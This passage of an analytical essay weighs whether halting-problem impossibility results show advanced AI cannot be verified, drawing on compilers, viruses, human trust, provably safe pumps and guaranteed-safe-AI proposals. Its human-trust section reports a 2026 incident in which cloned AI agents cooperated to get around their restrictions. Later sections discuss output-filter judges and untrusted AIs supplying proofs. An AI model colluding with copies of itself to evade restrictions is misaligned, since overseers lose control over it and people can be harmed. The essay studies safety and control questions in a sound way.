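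A prover has to check that at least one of the numbers falls between the start and end of any sequence of passes, however long, which is harder than checking single passes. Suppose reducing x lets the user reset y, and reducing y lets the user reset x. One of the numbers falls on every pass, but two passes can return both to their original values, so the loop may run forever. When a proposed measure fails, some provers use the sequence of steps where it failed to look for another.

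*Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a termination prover that could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, with nested loops and pointers. They tested it on device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. Drivers are a natural target because one that never returns can leave the rest of the system waiting.

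Termination provers still have considerable limitations. Many treat the product of two variables as if it could be any number, which is safe but means they sometimes answer "unknown" for programs that do stop. Programs with several threads running at once are even harder to handle. SV-COMP, a yearly competition for software verifiers that includes a termination category, treats wrongly declaring a program correct as the most serious error. Its usual scoring deducts 32 points for that, while a correct proof earns two points and an "unknown" earns none.

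### Cohen's virus

Computer security had a similar dispute long before the one about superintelligence. In 1984, Fred Cohen proved that perfect detection is impossible for computer viruses, which spread by copying themselves into other programs. He used the same kind of self-reference as the halting proof, with a program that runs a proposed detector on itself and spreads if and only if the detector clears it.

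Cohen pointed out that restricting how users share information, or limiting what programs can do with it, could still stop viruses from spreading. Most people wanted general-purpose computers that could exchange files, so these remedies had little appeal.

Defenders instead built scanners that searched files for pieces of known viruses. They later added rules for spotting suspicious code and simulated machines where they could watch a program run. Makers of operating systems introduced digital signatures and lists of approved programs, which let a computer refuse to run software that nobody had vouched for. These methods don't contradict Cohen's theorem, because none of them detects every virus without raising false alarms. In April 2010, for example, an update to McAfee's scanner mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus and disabled large numbers of computers.

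The theorem was a poor guide to what would go wrong. The ILOVEYOU worm, which spread around the world by email in 2000, was a simple script that did not use Cohen's paradox. Scanners missed it because their makers had not seen it before, and it spread because users opened the attachment.

This history partly supports each side. As the critics would expect, impossibility in general did not make defence useless. But the virus scanner's task was much harder than Leroy's or Klein's. They worked on software whose developers wanted a proof and could change the code to make one easier. A scanner has to classify finished programs written by strangers, some of whom are trying to evade detection. Checking a finished AI of unknown design would be closer to the scanner's task.

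### How far the parallel goes

Every proposed checker gets some program wrong or never finishes checking it. This does not show that one program defeats every checker, let alone that a particular AI is such a program. The step from "there is no general safety checker" to "nobody can verify this system" is therefore invalid, for AI as for compilers. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and argues that engineers could design an AI not to run every program.

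An AI may still be harder to verify than a compiler. A compiler's specification is unusually clear, because each source program determines what the machine code should do. Even so, CompCert's developers left a limit out of their description of the processor. Most compilers have even less to check against. Yang and colleagues remark that automated verification could not have caught many of the bugs they found, because nobody had written down precisely what the optimisations required. For an AI, somebody would have to write down what counts as harming people.

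Scale is another obstacle. Klein's team needed about 20 person-years to verify fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which they had designed with the proof in mind. One could accept every step of CSER's argument and still doubt that anybody will verify an advanced AI, for much the same reasons that nobody has verified all of Windows: it is enormous, it keeps changing, and no one has written down everything it is supposed to do.

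## The reply from human beings

Medical schools examine surgeons and hospitals watch them work, but no one has ever proved that a particular surgeon will never harm a patient on purpose. People still let surgeons operate on them. They also board planes that other people fly, and states put generals in charge of armies. If people should never trust an agent they can't verify, they are wrong to do any of this.

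Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. If the ability to run any program makes a superintelligence unverifiable, it makes people unverifiable too.

Compilers show that people can verify a particular program without a general safety checker. Human beings are a counterexample to a later step in the argument, from "nobody can verify it" to "nobody should trust it". Nobody has verified a human being, yet we can have good reason to trust one.

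### The obedient surgeon

The harm proof applies to people almost unchanged. Suppose a surgeon who obeys every written instruction is handed a note with instructions to run a program T on an input I by hand, and to cut her patient's artery if the calculation ends. With unlimited paper and time, she will harm her patient if and only if T halts on I. No algorithm can decide, for every such note, whether she will do harm.

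A real surgeon would throw the note away. Turing's man is a universal machine only while he is "subject to strict discipline", meaning he does nothing but follow the instructions. Most people could do this for a while, but they rarely want to, and never for just any instructions.

CSER make roughly this point. They write that a person could in principle execute any program, but that the programs people actually follow have "some logic" to them. They give the example of their own article, which they wrote for a reason. They conclude that we could hardly call humans "unpredictable in principle".

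A defender of the proofs would probably reply that having reasons doesn't make people predictable, and this reply has some force. A mathematician may have an excellent reason to start a search whose end nobody can foresee. Somebody else may also supply the reason, as a blackmailer does. But CSER are right that a theorem about all possible notes gives no information about the notes a surgeon is likely to receive and obey. They also concede that people are hard to anticipate, since nobody designed them to be predictable. Programmers can design software to be predictable, so CSER think an AI could be easier to deal with than a person in this respect.

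A checker trying to verify a surgeon would meet more elementary obstacles than the halting problem. Rice's theorem is about programs whose text the checker can read, and a surgeon has no such text. There is also no complete specification of what she should do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, but a fault might make both appear together.

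### Turing, Lucas and Whiteley

Philosophers had a similar exchange long before the dispute about containing superintelligence. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing considered the "mathematical objection" to the idea that machines can think. Suppose we build a machine to answer yes-or-no questions, describe a second machine to it, and ask whether the second machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. For some second machines, the first will answer wrongly or never answer. Such a case can be constructed with the same self-reference as in the halting proof. The objectors concluded that machines have a limitation that the human intellect does not.

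Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved the human intellect free of these limits. He admitted that people feel superior when they catch a machine out, but he gave this little weight because people often give wrong answers themselves. A person who defeats one machine hasn't defeated them all, since another may answer the same question correctly. The argument about checkers has the same gap.

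Alfonseca and colleagues open their paper with another line from Turing's essay, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." Turing explained that he was surprised largely because he did his calculations in a hurried, slipshod way and took risks. Such carelessness is a good reason to expect surprises from complicated machines, but it has little to do with undecidability.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, developed the mathematical objection into an argument that minds cannot be explained as machines. He later recalled, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), that he had written it in the wake of Turing's 1950 paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reconstructs his reasoning as follows. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, and Gödel showed how to construct a sentence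 that amounts to "I am not provable in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. The machine can never produce the sentence, but Lucas can see that it is true, so Lucas is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's theorems only gives a new machine with a new unprovable sentence.

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, did not believe that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle whether minds are machines, and he did not claim that they are. He answered Lucas with a trick of his own, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so if he is consistent, he can't assert it. The sentence is then true, and everybody except Lucas can assert it.

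The parallel isn't exact, because the machine's sentence is a statement of arithmetic, while Whiteley's depends on what "consistently assert" means in ordinary English. Still, the parallel makes it hard to see this kind of blind spot as unique to machines.

Lucas also has to assume that he is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Krajewski (2020) rejects Lucas's argument but thinks Gödel's theorems do imply that we cannot prove our own consistency. This is awkward for Haider, who used Löb's related theorem to argue that an AI can't establish its own safety, because people seem to be in much the same position when they try to vouch for their own reasoning.

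Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", and that people generally give them up on noticing them. This is a sensible reason to rely on someone, though it doesn't prove that the person is consistent. People trust a colleague who corrects her mistakes, and they don't first ask her to prove that she will never make any.

The parity argument does not depend on Lucas being wrong. Even if he is right that minds are not machines, a surgeon can still follow a program on paper, and an algorithm that predicted every surgeon who did so would still solve the halting problem. If minds can do things that no machine can, they are probably harder to verify than machines are.

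### Yampolskiy's opposite conclusion

Yampolskiy agrees that nobody can guarantee a safe human being, but he treats this as a reason to doubt that AI can be made safe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, propose to reduce the problem of making a general AI safe to the "Safe Human Problem" of making sure a particular human is safe. Both problems involve controlling an agent with at least human intelligence that can influence its surroundings. They list the methods people have tried on each other, including education, laws, religion, love and even eugenics, and judge that "success is not within reach". People still kill, lie and steal, "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with", and society can at best limit this behavior to a level it can survive.

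The reduction goes in the wrong direction for an impossibility argument. Reducing problem A to problem B means that a solution to B would also solve A, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker explain. It doesn't mean that A is unsolvable if B is. For example, we can reduce the question of whether 7 is prime to the halting problem by writing a program that stops if it finds a factor of 7 between 2 and 6 and otherwise runs forever. We can easily check that 7 is prime, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

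To show that AI safety is impossible, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker would need to argue that any method for making an AI safe would also make a human safe, and that nothing can make a human safe. The first claim is doubtful because programmers can rewrite an AI's code. They answer that changing a human's design through DNA is equally possible in theory, though they admit that it is harder in practice. The second claim rests on a long history of failure, which is discouraging but doesn't prove that success is impossible.

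In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy makes a different argument from human unsafety. Because "humans are not safe to themselves and others", an AI under their control may do unsafe things, perhaps on malicious orders. Handing control to the AI would leave people subject to its whims. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety. This is a serious problem, but verification would not solve it even if it were easy, because an AI proven to be perfectly obedient could still carry out a murderer's instructions.

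Yampolskiy put his view most bluntly in September 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026): "We could never create a safe human." Despite morals, ethics and lie detectors, he said, an employee may steal data and a spouse may cheat. But he also said that people have managed to live with one another because they have roughly equal power and intelligence, so a group can control any one of them. He expects this to stop working with something "a million times smarter". This concedes a good deal to the critics, because if groups can control people whom nobody has verified, the danger comes from the difference in power rather than the lack of a proof.

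### What trust in people rests on

A surgeon's patients have reasons to trust her besides the limits on her power, most obviously that she has operated on similar patients and they survived. An AI's record might be even stronger, since identical copies could build it up together over millions of cases. But that record would be much less informative once somebody retrained the AI or gave it a new kind of work. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy contrasted a program that schedules flights, whose likely errors a tester can list, with a system that does novel physics, where nobody can list in advance what it might invent.

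An agent's good record under supervision is also weaker evidence about what it will do unsupervised. This applies to people as well. For example, an official with no history of taking bribes may not have been offered a large one.

Patients also understand surgeons partly from their own experience. They know how tiredness, pride and resentment affect people, and that most people would recoil from cutting a stranger for no reason. An AI might have very different motives, even if it talked like a person. Turing touched on this difficulty in 1950, when he considered the complaint that a machine could never enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to try to make one enjoy them, but he said the inability would help make friendship between people and machines difficult.

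People are also limited in how fast they can do damage. A surgeon operates on one patient at a time, and a nurse who sees her reach for the wrong kidney may have time to warn her. A general can harm far more people, but only if others carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. An AI running on many computers might not need this cooperation and could act too fast for any supervisor to follow. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list the 2010 "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged within minutes, as a failure of AI trading software.

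The nurse is a useful check on the surgeon because she has her own judgement and conscience. A second copy of an AI may be a much worse check on the first. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, many of OpenAI's agents worked together to get around their restrictions. Yampolskiy described them as "clones of each other" and suggested that each could therefore regard protecting the others as protecting itself. That explanation is speculative, but whatever their motives, identical copies are likely to misjudge a situation in the same way. Designers could reduce this problem by having a different system or a person do the checking.

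Most of our reasons for trusting people might not apply to an AI, but none of those reasons concerns computability. Turing's clerk is a universal machine, yet he is slow, weak and easy to interrupt. A device that launches every missile in an arsenal whenever a particular sensor trips is far more dangerous, even though it can't run arbitrary programs and anyone who reads its one rule can predict what it will do.

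Nearly every adult could follow a program on paper, but people do not trust every adult to perform surgery. The ability to run any program therefore can't determine how much to trust someone, and it can't show that nobody should ever trust an AI. Parity with humans does not show how much trust an AI deserves, either. Yampolskiy mentions the possible standard that an AI be as safe as an average person doing a similar task, though he doubts that society would tolerate a machine that made mistakes as often as people do. Even if society did, a hospital can accept a surgeon's error rate partly because she treats one patient at a time and her colleagues catch some of her mistakes. The same error rate might be unacceptable in an AI that treated a million patients overnight.

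## The reply that systems can be built with their proofs

The most constructive reply to the impossibility proofs starts from designers' freedom to choose which program they build. Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle any program it is given. But many different programs could do the job a designer has in mind, and she needs only one that she can prove safe. If her proof fails, she can simplify the program and try again.

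Verification by construction means designing a system together with a proof that it meets its specification. CompCert and seL4 were both built this way. CSER allude to the approach when they note that programmers can write code that is easier to verify.

### A pump with a maximum dose

Consider a pump that gives a patient a drug in whole units over the course of one treatment. Requests for doses may come from a nurse, a button by the bed or another computer, and there is no limit on how many arrive. The specification is that the total amount delivered must never exceed a maximum, M. The controller runs this program:

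```
total = 0
repeat forever:
    wait for a request r (a whole number, 0 or more)
    if total + r <= M:
        deliver r units
        total = total + r
    otherwise:
        deliver nothing
```

If M is 10 and the requests are 4, 5, 3 and 1, the pump delivers 4 and then 5, refuses the 3 because it would bring the total to 12, and delivers the 1. After that it refuses every request for more than zero.

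Nobody could test the pump on every possible sequence of requests, because there are infinitely many. A proof can cover them all by means of a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and is still true after each pass. Here the invariant is that *total* equals the amount delivered so far and is no greater than M. The proof has two steps:

1. Before the first pass, *total* is 0 and the pump has delivered nothing. Since M is not negative, the invariant is true.
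2. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of some pass, and a request r arrives. If total + r is at most M, the amount delivered and *total* both rise by r, so they are still equal, and the program has just checked that the new total is no greater than M. If total + r is more than M, neither changes. Either way, the invariant is still true at the end of the pass.

The invariant is therefore true after the first pass, so it is true after the second, and by induction after every later pass. Step 2 holds for any r, so the conclusion applies to every sequence of requests, however long.

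The proof fails without the first half of the invariant, that *total* equals the amount delivered. If we knew only that the pump had delivered no more than M, *total* might still be 0 when the patient had already received M units, and the pump could then deliver M more. An invariant often has to state more than the specification does, and finding the right one is much of the work of verification.

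The proof also holds when nobody can predict the requests. Suppose another computer runs a program T on an input I and sends the pump a request for a thousand units if T halts. No algorithm can decide, for every T and I, whether that request will ever arrive, but the pump will refuse it if it does.

### Aligned systems from proved parts

Melo and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in their 2024 preprint, and at greater length in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Their informal proof that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models relies on a model that runs the proposed verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. But designers don't have to build such a model. They can start with a finite set of base models that they have proved to have the desired property, and build other models from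 these using only operations that they have proved to preserve it.

Designers can apply the operations any number of times, so the family of systems is infinite. One proof for each base model and one for each operation cover the whole family. The induction is the same as for the pump, but over construction steps instead of passes through the loop.

The hard part is finding operations that preserve the property. Suppose two components each output a number no greater than 10. A system that outputs the smaller number will stay within 10, but a system that adds them may output 20. Melo and colleagues give a good example for halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. They don't offer a comparable set of operations for alignment, and it is hard to think of one. A robot that cleans with bleach and a robot that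 cleans with ammonia may each be safe, but in the same bathroom they could produce a poisonous gas.

Their output filter avoids this difficulty. A second program, the judge, checks the model's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. If it returns False, the system replaces the output with a default that the judge accepts. The final output is therefore acceptable to the judge whatever the model does, and nobody has to understand the model to prove this. In their simplest example, a model estimates the probability that an image shows a cat but sometimes gives a number above 1 or below 0. A function that forces the result into the right range guarantees that it is a valid probability, but not that it is correct.

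The pump controller is a filter too. It needs no information about where the requests come from, and its default is to deliver nothing.

The filter works only if the model halts, because otherwise the judge never receives an output to examine. Designers can ensure this by cutting the model off after a fixed number of steps, as they already must with language models in use. The judge must also be a program that always finishes and approves at least one output for every input. Melo and colleagues assume that such a judge is given, and say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Finding a default may also be difficult. Delivering nothing satisfies the pump's specification, but an autopilot about to land a plane may have no safe default.

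Melo and colleagues warn that loops can break the guarantee. An agent built on a language model calls the model repeatedly, and the judge may have approved each output only on its own. A pump whose judge approved any single dose of up to 10 units could deliver 10 units every minute and kill the patient without the judge ever returning False. The real controller prevents this by keeping a running total. A judge for an AI agent would need to track something similar across thousands of actions, and it is far from obvious what it should add up.

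The agent might also never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to stop, or an objective that makes continued operation unprofitable:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is the cost of having run for time t. The cost always rises and eventually exceeds every possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does only if the agent maximises U. Whether a trained model pursues the objective its designers gave it is the problem their paper sets out to address. The counter is safer because it works whatever objective the agent pursues.

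They also claim that alignment becomes decidable once a model is certain to halt. This is true of their own example, because its inputs have a fixed length and one could in principle run the model on all of them, but it is not true of halting programs in general. The version of HaltMiscompile with a step limit always halts, yet no algorithm can decide, for every T and I, whether it compiles every program correctly.

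### Letting an untrusted AI write the proof

A proof as short as the pump's is easy to write by hand, but seL4's took a huge effort. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose having AI do this work. Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in his 1998 thesis. In this scheme, a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

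This arrangement relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust. The AI might fail to find a proof, or refuse to look for one, but it could not get a false proof past a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and they want people to keep control of the specification.

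The impossibility that Gumbau Mezquita claims does not apply to a proof checker, because a proof checker is not complete. It rejects any program submitted without a proof, even if the program is safe.

Some safe programs have no proof of safety. To see why, suppose that every safe pump controller had a proof that some reliable checker would accept. Given any controller, we could alternate between searching for a sequence of requests that makes it exceed M and searching for a proof that no such sequence exists. One search would always succeed, so we could decide whether any given controller is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out. This isn't a problem for the designer, who needs only one useful controller with a proof. But it conflicts with Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, unless one adds, as they do, that real computers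 have only finitely many states.

Proofs are hard to find because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will help by splitting a large proof into smaller ones. If a proof of length 2n splits into two independent halves, the search falls from about 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. When n is 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion.

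They cite two early results. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems without human help, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. These figures are old and concern mathematics, where somebody has already stated exactly what to prove. The remaining 17.4% are theorems that Meta's system failed to prove, not wrong proofs that were accepted, because the checker rejects wrong proofs. An AI that wrote verified software with the same success rate would leave some programs unfinished, but the checker would not accept faulty ones.

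Proving things about programs also requires invariants like the pump's. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates part of the work but relies on users to supply invariants when a program is complicated. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small case in which software did more of the work. An automated tool extracted the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add numbers and wrote it in Python. His group then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark called it a toy example, and addition is an easier case because everybody agrees on what the right answer is.

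### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, sets out a broader programme. By its definition, a guaranteed safe AI has three components besides the AI itself. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

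The pump's designers need no model of the patient, because the specification covers only the amount of drug delivered. If the specification required that the drug not damage the patient's liver, they would also need a model of how the drug affects the liver.

The verifier might prove that the probability of failure is below some limit, as safety rules in other industries often require, without having to prove that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

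They acknowledge that an uncertain world model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that an AI is safe for n steps according to the model, we should believe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it will be safe in reality. Over a thousand steps, the guarantee is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even when the proof is flawless.

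People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. The pump's proof already does this, since it covers every possible request. The method is less promising for a chatbot. Hardly any answer is provably harmless if a reader might do anything after reading it, and to rule out some reactions, we need a good reason to think that nobody will have them.

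The programme's examples vary in the same way. One is translating code from C to Rust, where the two programs must behave alike, much as with CompCert. Another is a household robot that must clean, carry things and ensure that "no harm comes to humans". Dalrymple and colleagues do not formally state that last requirement.

### What the proof leaves out

The main objection to verification by construction is that a proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the world. The pump's specification limits how much of the drug it can give but sets no minimum, so a pump that never delivered anything would meet it and might kill a patient who needed the drug. A maximum that is right for an adult could also be fatal to a child.

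The proof also treats *total* and r as ordinary whole numbers. Many processors store numbers in a fixed number of bits and wrap round to zero when a sum gets too large. Suppose the pump used eight bits, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255, and had delivered its maximum of 200 units. A request for 100 more would make the sum 300, which the processor would store as 44. Since 44 is below 200, the pump would deliver the overdose. The programmer could prevent this by checking whether r is at most M − total, but she would first have to notice that her model of the processor was wrong.

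Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, presses this objection against Tegmark and Omohundro and against Dalrymple and colleagues. He points out that proofs are about systems of symbols, whereas the threats are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They ruled out software failures from certain design flaws, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He adds that models of bridges give engineers estimates, not guarantees.

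Dickson's hardest case is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that her machine was the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden changes.

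A comment accompanying Dickson's essay objects that he has replaced a modest proposal with an impossible one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anybody. A machine could refuse every sequence missing from a list that biologists had approved. This is a good reply, and a proof about such a machine would resemble the pump's, but the biologists would still have to decide what belonged on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro do imagine the more ambitious version, in which biochemical AIs produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", so Dickson did not invent it.

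Other people sympathetic to formal methods share some of his doubts. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he quite liked formal verification but had seen many papers that substantially over-claimed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the programme's proponents, names Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Dickson's essay as the two most substantive critiques.

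Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry about world models more generally. They argue that any way of making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least lets people inspect those beliefs. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. The first argument is right, but the second is weaker because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for every plan the AI might try.

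They concede most of the problem with "harm". They call it a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases, and they note that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world. Designers could instead require that an AI never give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Or they could choose something easier to measure, such as the number of reported injuries, but a capable AI might then find ways to reduce reports without reducing injuries. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

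Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal objective for the AI to optimise. That is a fair point about training, but a person testing a finished system can recognise many harmful answers without being able to define harm, whereas a proof can't begin without a definition. For now, verification by construction is most convincing for narrower requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time.

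The lack of an agreed definition of harm is a serious obstacle, but it does not follow from computability theory. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a perfect specification existed. The designer of a particular system can do without a general safety checker, but she still needs the specification. Melo and colleagues mention arguments that a computable function may be unable to capture human values because those values contradict one another. If so, people will have to decide which values should give way. With an algorithm for the halting problem, the pump's designers could determine whether any given controller would ever exceed M, but they would still have to ask a doctor what M should be.

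## Accepting the parallel and arguing from the stakes

A defender of the impossibility proofs can escape the charge that they prove too much without showing that an AI differs from a compiler. In the stakes reply, she accepts the supposedly absurd conclusion that nobody can guarantee ordinary software either, and adds that people have managed without a guarantee only because ordinary software can't destroy them.

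Now that CompCert and seL4 have been formally verified, ordinary software is unverifiable only in the sense that something might still go wrong, which is also true of bridges. In that sense, the claim that nobody can verify an advanced AI doesn't distinguish AI from anything else, so the argument has to depend on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do.

### Smartphones and missile codes

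Alfonseca and colleagues give a version of the stakes reply at the end of their paper. They write that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of absolute safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes and starts a nuclear war. Yet people use their phones every day and nothing of the kind has happened, so "for all practical purposes" we are confident that we are not in one of the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that we can assume the same "practical safety" for a superintelligence, partly because it is hard to make assumptions about machines that learn.

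Here Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of what CSER would say a month later. They even write that computability theory "cannot answer" whether practical confidence carries over.

Their doubt is still reasonable. We are confident about phones partly because of their track record and partly because of their surroundings. An ordinary app has no launch codes to transmit and doesn't search for them. A new superintelligence would have no track record, and it might search for whatever it needed. But these reasons concern what the machine could do and what people know about it, and they don't depend on the halting problem.

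### Failures that nobody can repair

Yampolskiy has made the stakes reply more often than anyone. On The Great Simplification, he said that some people respond to his impossibility results with "There is no safe software. We all know that," and ask why he bothers to say so. His reason is that he thinks controlling a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with perpetual motion. It would have to never make a mistake, however capable the AI became and whoever tried to corrupt it.

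Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that AI safety researchers have to aim for no successful attacks, while security engineers can aim for fewer, because the consequences of failure differ. When ordinary computer security fails, somebody loses money or privacy, or in bad cases a life, and the defenders get another chance. If the safety mechanism of a general AI fails, everyone may lose everything. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect a "probabilistically safe system" at best, and they don't think that is enough.

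*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) goes further and says that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". This can't be quite right, because a 1% chance of extinction, though terrible, is much better than a 50% chance. Yampolskiy seems to agree by the end of the article, where he says that we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts and that this is a lot better than doing nothing.

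He and Spellchecker also propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which states that every security system will eventually fail. They add that if yours hasn't failed, "just wait longer". They offer no proof of the theorem, and no observation could refute it, because a system that hasn't failed yet could still fail later. Yampolskiy more modestly calls it a thesis in his 2022 article.

A small risk every year does not by itself make failure certain. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of failure within a century is about 63%, and failure becomes practically certain in the long run. But if engineers halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the chance that the system ever fails is less than 2%. Yampolskiy needs a reason to think the risk won't fall this way. His reason is a forecast that the AI will keep getting more capable while its guards do not, and that forecast may well be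 right.

Yampolskiy's point about testing is stronger. On The Great Simplification, he said that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable system could already be dangerous during the test. That would make it very hard to build the kind of track record that makes people trust their phones. Showing by testing alone that errors are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion trials without an error, and Yampolskiy thinks the first error might be a catastrophe that prevents any further trials.

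### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

The view that ordinary software is unverifiable long predates the dispute about superintelligence. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail for social reasons. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it and use it, and nobody would do this for the long and tedious proofs that programs require. They imagined a programmer feeding 20,000 lines of code to an automatic verifier, and predicted that the verifier would never accept the code, because any human artifact of that size has faults. The worry was reasonable at the time, but Klein's team later obtained a machine-checked proof for a kernel nearly half that size.

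Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, objected on more philosophical grounds that the idea of verifying a program relies on an ambiguity. We can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee what a physical process will do. He concluded that a "generally applicable and completely reliable" way of guaranteeing a program's performance was not even theoretically possible.

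*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a good modern example. A proof from a computer's circuit diagram might show that a certain program can't change the middle one of three neighbouring memory cells. In a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly rewrites the two outer cells until the electrical disturbance changes the middle one. The proof about the diagram is still correct, but real transistors don't behave exactly as the diagram assumes.

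Fetzer's article made people angry. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, protested that he had misrepresented the field by supposing that it aimed at an absolute guarantee. Writing on a mailing list about system safety, Ladkin (2019) recalled the row in *Fetzer* and offered a refutation a few lines long. He argued that to verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and that if every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes a single step, so verification can't be impossible.

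Ladkin's refutation succeeds against the claim that nobody can verify any running program. It does little against the claim in Fetzer's abstract, because a specification that everything satisfies guarantees nothing about performance. The letter's complaint is more useful here, because if verifiers never promised certainty about physical machines, Fetzer was right about the machines but wrong about what verifiers claimed. A defender of the stakes reply can agree with Fetzer about the machines, and Yampolskiy does quote him. But Fetzer's argument doesn't involve undecidability, and it would apply even to a machine running a three-line program whose behavior anyone could work out on paper.

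Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from rowhammer than Yampolskiy would. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and they say they don't want one. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they object that developers who know as little as today's do will *predictably* fail. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, not one with faulty seatbelts. This is also an argument from the stakes, but it doesn't require anybody to care about the last one-in-a-billion risk. Answering it would require evidence about how AIs turn out when people train them.

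### A billion chances to go wrong

Yampolskiy's version does require people to care about very small risks, and some arithmetic shows why he might. Suppose an AI makes a catastrophic error in only one decision in a billion, and that its decisions are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. As with a world model that might be wrong at every step, the chances of avoiding an error multiply, so over a billion decisions the chance of at least one error is:

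1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

So an AI that is right 99.9999999% of the time still has about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe over a billion decisions. A person making one decision a second would take nearly 32 years to make that many, but a thousand copies of an AI, each making a thousand decisions a second, would take less than 17 minutes. To bring the chance of catastrophe down to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

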